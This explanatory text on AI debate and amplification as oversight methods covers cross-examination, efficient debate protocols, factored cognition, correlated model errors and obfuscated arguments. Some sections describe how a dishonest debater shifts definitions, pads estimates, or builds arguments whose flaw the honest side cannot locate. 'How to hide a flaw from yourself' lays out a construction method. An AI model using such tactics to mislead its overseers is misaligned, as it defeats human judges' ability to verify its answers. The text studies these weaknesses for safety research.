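Tracing a dispute gets harder when the debaters use words instead of counts. Barnes and colleagues had people debate tricky physics problems before judges who did not know the subject. They wanted the judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest side ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then limited debaters to one disputed claim at a time and 250 characters per argument. The dishonest side responded by shifting its definitions.

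One of their examples concerns prime numbers. The primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, but a dishonest debater says there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent challenges the first part, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each part is defensible when examined alone, so a judge who looks at only one part doesn't see that the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

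Barnes and colleagues address this with cross-examination. A debater picks one of the opponent's earlier claims and writes a question about it. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after making the claim, when it had no information about which part would be attacked. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters, and the judge sees both.

Here the question would be whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, only 7 is left and the second part is false. If it answers yes, the honest debater can accept both parts and dispute the addition. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The rules allow a debater to ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to present. If copies answered "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability, ten tries would produce both answers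 99.8% of the time.

If the debater is a language model, a developer can make a copy that hasn't seen the later messages by removing them from the model's input. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two in which one partner leaves the room before the debate begins. If a debater seems to have changed a definition to suit their argument, the absent partner can say what the words would have meant before the debate.

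In theory, cross-examination also raises the class of problems that debate can handle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. A state of the computation may be too large to describe in the debate, and the judge cannot determine it without cross-examination. A debater can use cross-examination to ask separate copies of the opponent about one small piece of that state at a time. Because the copies cannot communicate, they can only be consistent if the opponent settled on the whole state in advance. As with the original PSPACE result, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

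In an amplified system, cross-examination would help most when two subsystems interpret the same subquestion differently. If one copy counts a partly allowable dinner as allowable and the other doesn't, one question about the word "allowable" can expose the difference without ten rounds of searching. The judge still has to tell a change of meaning from a change of wording, because two honest copies may answer a vague question in different words. In training, a debater also benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent's copies while staying consistent with its own. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium, so training may never converge.

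### Writing the whole computation out

Researchers also use "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a faulty step. Alice could hand over all 1,024 verdicts with a running tally. Bob could then name entry 417, and the judge would read its receipt and the tallies before and after it. This takes one exchange instead of ten rounds. The formal definition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly-efficient debate covers both procedures. It allows anyone to question separate copies of a debater and the judge to read only selected parts of the transcript.

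"Doubly-efficient" means the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation and the judge needs far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. During training, the debaters predict what people would say and the judge asks actual people, so only the judge's questions take human time. After training, nobody asks people, and one model's answer stands unless the other model objects.

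The paper starts with a protocol that repeatedly halves the disputed computation. Debater A claims that a program returns "yes" and states what the program's memory holds halfway through. Debater B says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. For a program that runs for T steps and uses S units of memory, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T, and the judge does work proportional to S log T. The judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the program runs. But the judge must read a full memory state in each round, which is slow for a program that uses a lot of memory.

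If A writes out the whole computation, the judge's work no longer depends on S. B gives the location of an error, and the judge reads only that entry and the few earlier entries it depends on. If A's answer is correct, A can run the program once and copy down each step, and B has no error to find. If A's answer is wrong, the transcript must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it, even if A has unlimited computing power, and B can find such a step by running the program too.

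People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for variable judgement. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. A leaves out one study and estimates a ¾ probability that a human rater would see a clear flaw in it. If B thinks this estimate is wrong, B stops the debate and human raters judge the study. A wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to ¾; otherwise B wins. If B doesn't object, a random draw based on A's estimate settles the step. The debaters generate the random number jointly by questioning copies of each other, so neither can rig it.

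In this version, the number of human judgements depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in what raters say. If every rater probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. However, the constants are so large that with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis might reduce that a lot. The protocol also guarantees only that the honest side wins with probability at least three fifths, so a developer would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

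The main drawback of writing everything out is the extra work for the debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a software project. In a recursive debate, a reviewer can question one function, then one line of that function, then the behaviour of the library that the line calls. The judge finally checks which version of the library is installed. Without recursion, the coding model has to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. With everything written out, though, an efficient honest debater can always win. This can fail in recursive debates because sometimes neither side can find the error.

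Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may reach answers through computations that have no transcript short enough for people to check.

### How many bits the judge must read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort in bits. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and OR that each combine two bits into one. For a circuit with s gates, they prove that the judge needs to read at most

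log₂ s + 3

bits. The proof uses the written-out form of cross-examination. Alice argues that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate. The judge reads its number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the value Alice gave for it (one bit) and the values of its two inputs (two bits). If Alice's value doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. He also wins if he names the final gate and Alice has written 1 there, since that contradicts her own case. Otherwise Alice wins.

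Suppose the company asks whether all 1,024 claims are allowable. Each claim supplies one bit, 1 for allowable and 0 for not. A tree of 1,023 AND gates combines the bits and outputs 1 only if they are all 1. Numbering the gates takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13 bits in total instead of 1,024.

Suppose every claim is allowable and Alice falsely argues for 0. She has to write 0 at the final gate. If she writes 1 for both of its inputs, Bob names that gate, because 1 AND 1 is not 0. She can avoid this by writing 0 for one of the inputs, but that input is the output of another gate, where she faces the same problem. At the bottom of the tree, the inputs are the claims, which are all 1, and she can't change them. Bob can therefore always find a gate with a wrong output. If at least one claim is not allowable, Alice writes the true values and every gate Bob might name is correct.

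For this question, the judge reads slightly fewer bits by following a single branch. Alice points left or right at each of the ten levels to reach a claim she says is not allowable, and the judge then reads that claim's bit. The judge reads 11 bits in total, and Alice writes 10 of them instead of 1,023. But this method adds one bit for each level of the circuit. If a million gates form a single chain, with each gate feeding the next, the judge may have to read about a million bits, compared with 23 for the written-out method.

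Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result from circuits to debates in general by applying cross-examination to the judge. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step the judge's program would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one. The judge checks only that step. The bound therefore depends on the size of the judge's program, which can be much smaller than the computation under dispute.

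The paper's conclusion mentions the judge making about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum for any problem in which every input bit matters. If the judge's program had a trillion gates, the proven bound on how much the judge reads would be 43 bits.

The debaters may still do a lot of work. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates (about a billion), the judge reads 33 bits, but Alice has to compute and write down a billion values, which take up about 134 megabytes. Bob has to check them until he finds a mistake, or check them all if there is none. Query complexity does not count any of this work, and the transcript grows in proportion to the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would be enough if the debaters had limited computing power or the judge were a language model.

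Bits are also an imperfect measure of human effort. Of the 13 bits in the expense example, ten only specify where to look. The other three are the gate's value and its two inputs. At the bottom of the tree, each input is the status of a claim, which a person can establish from a receipt in two minutes. In a dispute over a city's transit system, one bit could represent whether a neighbourhood should lose its bus route, and a person might need weeks to decide that.

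To defend a count of 352 in a written-out debate, a distilled model in an amplified system would have to produce all 512 verdicts behind that count, which is the work distillation was meant to avoid.

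## What the decomposition has to get right

A debate between subsystems can settle a conflict correctly only if the sub-answers together settle the parent question and each subquestion makes sense without the parent question's context. Halving a pile of expense claims is an unusually safe split because each half is a smaller version of the same task, the two counts add up to the total, and a person can judge a receipt without seeing the rest of the pile. Both sides of the debate also have to accept the aggregator before they start arguing. When one subsystem makes a mistake, another has to disagree with it, or no debate begins.

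### Sub-answers that settle the parent

The general assumption is usually called the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. As Harth explains it, every question splits into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Amplification needs this to hold at every level of difficulty. If the current model can answer very hard questions, but the person cannot split slightly harder ones into parts it can manage, progress stops there. This can happen even when a good split exists, because the person may never think of it.

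Shah drew a similar distinction in the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In his strong version of the hypothesis, a person can either answer any question directly or split it and combine the replies correctly. His weak version says only that a tree exists in which the person can verify each leaf and each combining step, and never approves a wrong answer when the sub-answers are right. Amplification needs the strong version because the person does the splitting, but the weak version is enough for debate if the debaters can find the tree themselves.

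Even the weak version requires a lot of the person, as the research organisation Ought (2020) showed in an experiment with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it. Each judge saw a single step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

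The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the rule for combining estimates was tuned afterwards to fit the data, accuracy was 55% with the claim alone, 65% with quotes and 69% with subclaims and quotes. With subclaims and quotes, the procedure accepted one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. Ought does not claim that the difference between the two kinds of tree is significant.

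One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The two subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. These don't establish that the reviewer was glad to see the politics spread, and in fact the reviewer was glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. Judges missed this gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no sentence in the review describes the gap.

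Language models can also make mistakes when combining correct sub-answers. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested questions that require linking two facts, in a multilingual setting. In up to 18% of cases, models answered both subquestions correctly but got the combined question wrong. A debate that only searches the sub-answers for errors would miss this kind of failure.

### Context left behind

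Another film-review claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Someone who had read the whole review would know that the reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of whom had finished college. But the evidence was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and it was hard to find a quote of about 200 characters that conveyed it.

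Recent tests have measured this loss in language models. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studies pipelines in which each stage passes one message to the next and the later stages never see the original question. It reports accuracy losses of up to 40 percentage points. That figure combines the effects of losing the question and losing the earlier steps, so it does not show which matters more. The paper also cites a 2023 comparison on four question-answering tasks with one Claude-family model. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 86.0%, writing out subquestions and answering them in a single context scored 85.6%, and answering each subquestion in a fresh context scored 81.8%. Nearly all of the drop in this comparison came from isolating the subquestions rather than from splitting the question.

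Other evidence supports giving a model one part at a time. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) collected tasks that a model had solved in each of three separate attempts, then set several of them together. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that need little reasoning. On most datasets, fewer than 1% of responses reached the length limit, so lack of room doesn't explain the drop. Models therefore do better with less to do at once, but they also need to know what the work is for. The obvious compromise is to send the original question down the tree along with each subquestion. In the dinner-for-two example, a copy that knows the company wants to find out how many claims it can pay in full is more likely to read "allowable" correctly.

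### An aggregator accepted beforehand

In the film-review experiment, several judges rated each step, and the researchers had to choose how to combine the ratings. One option was to take almost the lowest rating and accept the step if that rating was above 29%. With that rule, the procedure classified 67% of claims correctly. With the same ratings, taking the median and requiring at least 75% classified 55% correctly. A debater who could propose the rule after seeing the ratings could therefore often determine the verdict.

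The rule that rejects a claim for one weak step also becomes stricter as trees grow. If judges approve each sound step 80% of the time, independently, a tree of four sound steps will pass only about 41% of the time, and a tree of twenty about 1%. Tolerating some weak steps would let more true claims through, but also more false ones, since one bad step is usually enough to support a false claim. The choice depends on which mistake is worse, and Ought cared most about not accepting false claims.

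For the expense claims, the aggregator also determines what the subsystems must report. If the rule is addition, each half of the pile can return a single number. If the company wants to count duplicate bills only once, the two totals are not enough, and each half has to return a list of its bills to compare. If the debaters discover this only after they reach claim 417, they will have argued for ten rounds over a tree that could not have produced the right total. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because both servers run a program that already specifies every combining step. For messier questions, the aggregator also needs to be fairly stable, so that small errors in the sub-answers do not become a large error in the parent answer.

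### Errors that nobody disputes

Suppose 701 claims are allowable. The first run wrongly refuses claim 88, and the second wrongly refuses claim 903. Both report 700, so a system that compares only totals has nothing to debate. The runs would disagree one level down, on the counts for both halves of the pile, because claim 88 is in the first half and claim 903 is in the second.

Comparing only the totals from two runs is a common mistake. At the earlier error rate of one verdict in a thousand, if 700 claims are in fact allowable, two independent runs will report the same total about 30% of the time, and about a third of those matching totals will be wrong. Comparing verdicts claim by claim removes almost all of this risk, as long as the runs err independently.

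They often don't, even when the models come from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of 130 language models overlap on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement is misleading here, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their score therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that could remain:

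similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues grouped the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. If this continues, disagreement between models will reveal a smaller share of their errors, just as people find it harder to spot those errors themselves.

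*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors between more accurate models. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

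Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what a given correlation does to oversight. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The same formula applies to wrong verdicts on the expense claims. When p₁ and p₂ are both one in a thousand, a correlation of 0.26 raises the share of piles with a shared error from one in a thousand to nearly one in four. If the copies always failed together, they would make about one shared error per pile and never disagree.

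The figure of 0.26 is the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found between models of different families, using a simple classifier that reads each model's internal activations. Within families it was 0.36. Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, using a second model from another family reduced the rate of shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose slightly. The models made so many errors that chance overlap accounted for about half of the shared false acceptances. For a system that errs once in a thousand verdicts, chance overlap is tiny and correlation matters far more. By the same formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of piles with a shared error from about 31% to 23%. It is uncertain whether correlations measured on error-prone models carry over to very accurate ones.

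Correlated errors hurt voting more than they hurt debate. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A debate needs only one dissenter to start, so the same models could have reached that figure with a perfect judge. Fifteen copies of one model would presumably include fewer useful dissenters.

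A developer can also look for errors in the claims that models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, which the developer can detect without knowing the right answer. Asking whether claim 417 is allowable and then whether it should be refused would expose a copy that tends to say yes, but not one that misreads the minibar rule, because that copy would answer both questions consistently. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank agreed claims by how likely they are to be shared errors. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time. On new datasets this fell to between 64% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A system could use such a ranking to choose which agreements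 to debate.

Another possible warning sign is a conflict between a model's direct answer and the answer it reaches through subquestions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) examined such conflicts in GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 67% of them came from missing knowledge, which no way of splitting the question could supply. In some of the others, decomposition did harm. For example, Gemini correctly named the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park when asked directly, but got it wrong after splitting the question. Such conflicts are good reasons to distrust an answer, but debate cannot resolve them when both debaters lack the relevant fact.

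### Wentworth's case against factoring problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that people cannot split most intellectual problems well, and that evidence of this is all around us. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, and he was not reassured by its defenders' reply that everyone in HCH is trying to help, because he thought most real bureaucrats are too. In his view, bureaucracies fail because coordination is scarce, and so are people who can work across two specialisms. A business owner and a lawyer who both mean well will usually write a worse contract than a business owner who knows the law. Wentworth granted that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. But an alignment method has to split every subproblem it meets, and one that people can't split without losing something important could ruin the result.

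He also cited a 2018 experiment by the organisation behind the film-review study. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes, but each had only ten minutes before handing the notes and code to somebody new. In total, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody had time to find. A participant told Wentworth that people spent most turns catching up, until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Another participant remembered real progress whenever the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

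The experiment is weak evidence about trees of subquestions. The players worked in sequence and had little practice, and there was no comparison group of people working alone. Shah said he had predicted the poor results and still expected factoring to work for AI systems. Copies of one model don't have careers to compete over, and a developer who works out a good protocol can give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the system would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies no human organisation has tried. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols but thought it should then be central to the proposals, and that people should be testing it. The point about size didn't persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

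Wei Dai questioned the comparison with companies for a different reason: economic theories of why organisations waste effort mostly assume that their members want different things, and copies of one person would not. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems, because it is hard to know how much each piece of work contributed. He added a danger specific to large trees. If some copies return messages that are persuasive for reasons other than truth, the copies above will tend to pass them on, and the most persuasive ones will reach the top even though nobody intended to deceive.

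Wentworth called his post a one-sided rant and warned that his considered views were milder. His argument is strongest against Shah's strong version of factored cognition, where people must find the decomposition. It has less force where AI debaters find the tree of subquestions and people check only one path through it. Wentworth was just as scornful of debate, though, and compared it to an extremely long jury trial. The four-point drop from answering subquestions in isolation suggests that language models lose much less than the relay players did, at least on short factual questions. Nobody has shown the same for a problem as large as designing a transit system.

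### Debate without the tree

Demski proposed a justification for debate that does not start from a decomposition. It assumes that if a proposal is bad by a person's own standards, there is an explanation, which he calls a defeater, that would convince the person of this. It also assumes that any misleading defeater has a defeater of its own. Under these assumptions, the judge needs only a supply of good objections.

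*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a game in which one side makes a proposal and the two sides take turns to object or concede. The judge rates each contribution when it is made, assuming that nobody will refute it. A side that makes a convincing objection gains one point, and the other side loses two. A side that concedes loses nothing further. Suppose Alice proposes a total of 700 and Bob objects that two of the hotel bills are the same. If the judge is convinced, Bob gains a point and Alice loses two. If the bills were for two different rooms, Alice can say so, and if that convinces the judge, she gains a point and Bob loses two.

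The unequal scores discourage false objections. If the other side refutes a false objection with probability r, making it earns 1 − 2r points on average, so a debater gains from it only when r is below one half. With a penalty of one point, the average would be 1 − r, and a debater would gain from lying whenever the lie had any chance of going unrefuted. But the same calculation applies to honest objections. If a liar can talk the judge out of a true objection more than half the time, the honest side scores higher by staying silent.

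Demski's judge considers each statement on its merits rather than assuming that large claims are true until an opponent disproves them. This makes the game safer with a fallible judge, but also less powerful. In complexity terms, it reaches NP but not necessarily PSPACE. Nobody can assess "700" on its merits without the 34-hour recount, so for a question like this the judge would need help from an amplified system, which again requires the decomposition tree.

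Shah suspected that Demski's assumptions still implied the kind of tree that weak factored cognition requires. A judge could check any claim by asking for the best defeater, then for the best defeater of that, and the answers would form such a tree. After a long exchange, Shah conceded that the assumptions do not seem to imply weak factored cognition. Demski conceded that the benefit he had claimed for unequal scores depends on odd assumptions, under which debate may be doomed anyway.

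They came to agree that the difficulty was whether arguments ever end. If the honest side can eventually make a true statement to which no convincing false reply exists, and the debate is long enough to reach it, the honest side can end the argument. If every statement has a convincing reply, true or not, the game cannot distinguish honesty from dishonesty under any scoring rule. Demski suspects that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything. He still hopes that replies to true statements are much harder to find, so that training settles on honesty first.

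### Arguing about the decomposition itself

Debaters can help catch a bad split if the rules let them attack it. In Harth's description of debate, one side argues from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. The opponent may accept both B and C but deny that C follows from B. The first side must then set out the reasoning behind that step, and the opponent picks a part of it to attack. In a decomposition tree, this amounts to letting debaters also dispute, at every node, whether these sub-answers, combined in this way, answer the parent question.

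Bob could then accept 352 and 348 as correct counts but deny that the total is their sum. If Alice replied that adding is right because no bill appears in both halves, Bob could name claims 112 and 903 as a counterexample, and the judge could compare the two receipts in four minutes. The same rule would have helped with the film that China banned, because an opponent who could write explanations could have pointed out that the subclaims did not address what pleased the reviewer. The rule also gives the honest side a reply to an opponent who chooses a split to hide a flaw.

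But any defence of a split is a new argument with its own split. Alice may say that the two bills match because the employee booked two rooms, and that the policy allows two rooms when a colleague is travelling too. Bob can dispute whether those two facts are enough to make both bills allowable, and Alice's reply will also consist of parts and a claim that the parts suffice. The debaters follow only one such challenge at a time, so the tree does not grow unmanageably wide, but the debate can become very long. It ends when the judge can see that a step follows without further argument.

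A losing debater has an incentive to postpone that moment. If the rules allow ten rounds, exactly enough to trace a total down to one receipt, each round about the split leaves one fewer for searching the receipts. A debater who expects to lose on claim 417 can instead question the addition at the top and hope that the rounds run out first. Setting the aggregator before the debate removes the easiest of these challenges, but it also rules out Bob's objection if nobody thought of duplicates beforehand.

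## Flawed arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A debate can fail even if the question was split correctly and the judge makes no mistakes, because the honest debater has to know which branch contains the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a kind of argument that takes this knowledge away, which they call an obfuscated argument. It has these properties:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
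- A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but there are so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to reach one of the flaws.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

In an obfuscated argument, the opponent knows that one of the claims is false but not which one, even when every claim is clear and the conclusion follows from them. A long argument isn't necessarily obfuscated. In the dispute over 1,024 expense claims, Bob can count each half and see where Alice's number is wrong. Ambiguity is a different problem, because when a debater shifts the meaning of "between 5 and 10", the opponent knows what is wrong and only has trouble showing it to the judge. A set of true claims that together suggest something false is also different, since the opponent can deny that they support the conclusion.

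### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in the physics debates at OpenAI. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. People who had studied the problems argued for the right and wrong answers.

Barnes and colleagues first had debaters exchange free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judge the transcripts. These workers tended to rush, but the team found that debates were unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then ran most debates internally, looking for ways the dishonest side could win and changing the rules to prevent them. When it later recruited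 judges online, it accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected for careful readers who didn't already know the physics.

The team thought several of the rule changes worked, including cross-examination and the limit of one disputed claim per round. Some dishonest debaters could still stall by returning to the same question, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next branch. A debater who knew where a real flaw was could regain those points by winning.

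Debaters also needed to state probabilities, which made simple win-or-lose scoring a problem. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, that debater will look better 98% of the time. The team therefore switched to a scoring rule under which accurate probabilities earn the most on average.

None of these rules helps when the honest debater can't find the flaw. An early case was a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so its water would go further. The honest side was fairly sure this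 was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake. It could have used the perpetual motion argument, but then the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments about an unfamiliar subject, which debate is supposed to avoid.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The only obvious way to find the flaw was to check every step. Arguments for the right answers could look much the same. In two partly written examples, less than half of the argument took around 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side. If each of an argument's 60 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument holds only about 55% of the time.

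This evidence is suggestive but doesn't include a measured failure rate. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. It had written a number of these arguments and judged informally that a practised debater could produce more. The team also had not systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

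Barnes and Christiano describe how to build these arguments. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help support the answer. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure on each of those two claims.

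Formal logic shows why this works. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because it leads from a true claim to a false one. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true has a 50% chance of picking the false assertion. Splitting both assertions in a similar way gives four, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each about 99.9% likely to be true. The dishonest debater can build this argument without knowing which assertion is false.

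### A number that nobody can factor

The standard example concerns prime numbers. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding either of them. The simplest such test uses the fact that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, the remainder is 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test is a more reliable version of the same idea.

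The number has to be large enough that neither debater can factor it. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that conventional computers still cannot factor RSA-2048. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that, with the best known method, RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number.

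Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob has run a primality test, and both of them know the claim is false. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice only needs to rule out factors up to the square root. She divides that range into q intervals and claims of each that it contains no prime factor. If all q claims were true, the number would be prime. But exactly one is false, because the smaller of RSA-2048's two prime factors is in one of the intervals. Alice sets the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, this factor is equally likely to be in any interval.

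Bob has to challenge one interval, and with nothing to guide him he picks the right one with probability 1/q. Alice splits that interval into q smaller ones, and he has to guess again. The probability that he is still on the right path after d levels is

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^(−d).

With ten intervals per level, Bob's chance of still being in the interval that contains the factor is 10% after one level and 0.1% after three. It takes about 308 levels to get down to a single number, which the judge can check with one division. Bob's chance of ending on the factor is then about one in 10^308. After one wrong guess, everything Alice then claims about the chosen interval is true, so the judge's check favours her.

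Alice only has to write down about 3,000 interval boundaries, but to be sure of winning, Bob would have to factor the number or check every interval. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that checking everything eliminates the efficiency gain that recursive debate was supposed to bring. The original PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* warns that for real systems, identifying a flawed sub-claim may be much harder than creating it.

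Bob could instead defend his position by presenting the test and a proof that it works. But Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate, which is what Bob says about her intervals. In both cases, one debater says every step is right and the other says that each step is probably right but at least one is wrong. Bob's steps are all correct, but so are almost all of Alice's. If one step in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has only about a 1% chance of finding it.

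Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The proof is fairly short, and Bob may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in it would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find one would then be good evidence that there isn't one. They worry more about subjects in which the judge can't tell how hard a mistake would be to find. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

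### When the expense claims become obfuscated

If only one of Alice's 1,024 verdicts is wrong, Bob reaches it every time because he can count each half of the expense claims before choosing one. If he had to choose blindly, he would reach it on average once in 1,024 debates.

A distilled model could put Bob in roughly that position. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which debaters can count small sets exactly but only estimate large ones. For the expense claims, suppose both debaters happen to know that the correct total is 700, but they can count only up to 16 claims exactly and must estimate anything larger. Alice says the total is 708. She estimates each half, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to 708. On average, each estimate is now four too high. Bob's own estimates aren't precise enough to show which of hers is further off, so he guesses.

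Alice does the same at each level, and the average excess keeps halving. After five rounds, 32 claims are left, and her count is on average only a quarter of a claim too high. Bob can now count both halves exactly, but if the estimates along the way were good, there is probably no error left to find. Alice has won with a total that both of them knew was wrong. The pile and the method of splitting it are the same as before, and the only difference is that Bob could not count the larger halves.

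### The same problem without a debate

Amplification can go wrong in the same way without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the person in an amplified system asks whether RSA-2048 is prime and splits the search for factors into ten intervals, then splits each interval into ten twice more, giving 1,000 intervals. For each one, a copy of the model reports that it finds no factor, and 999 of the intervals do contain none. The person combines these answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Distillation then trains the model to give that answer directly.

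Asking the copies for probabilities would help only a little. If each of the 1,000 copies is 99.9% sure of its answer and the person treats their errors as independent, the person would calculate about a 37% chance that all the answers are right. That is a useful warning, but a sound 1,000-step argument would get the same figure if the model were equally unsure of each step.

When a reader asked how the problem affects amplification, Barnes answered that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a decomposition can give a wrong answer and still look just like a good one that gives a right answer, and sometimes the only way to tell them apart is to unpack the whole tree of questions. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe obfuscation as a possible limit on both debate and amplification.

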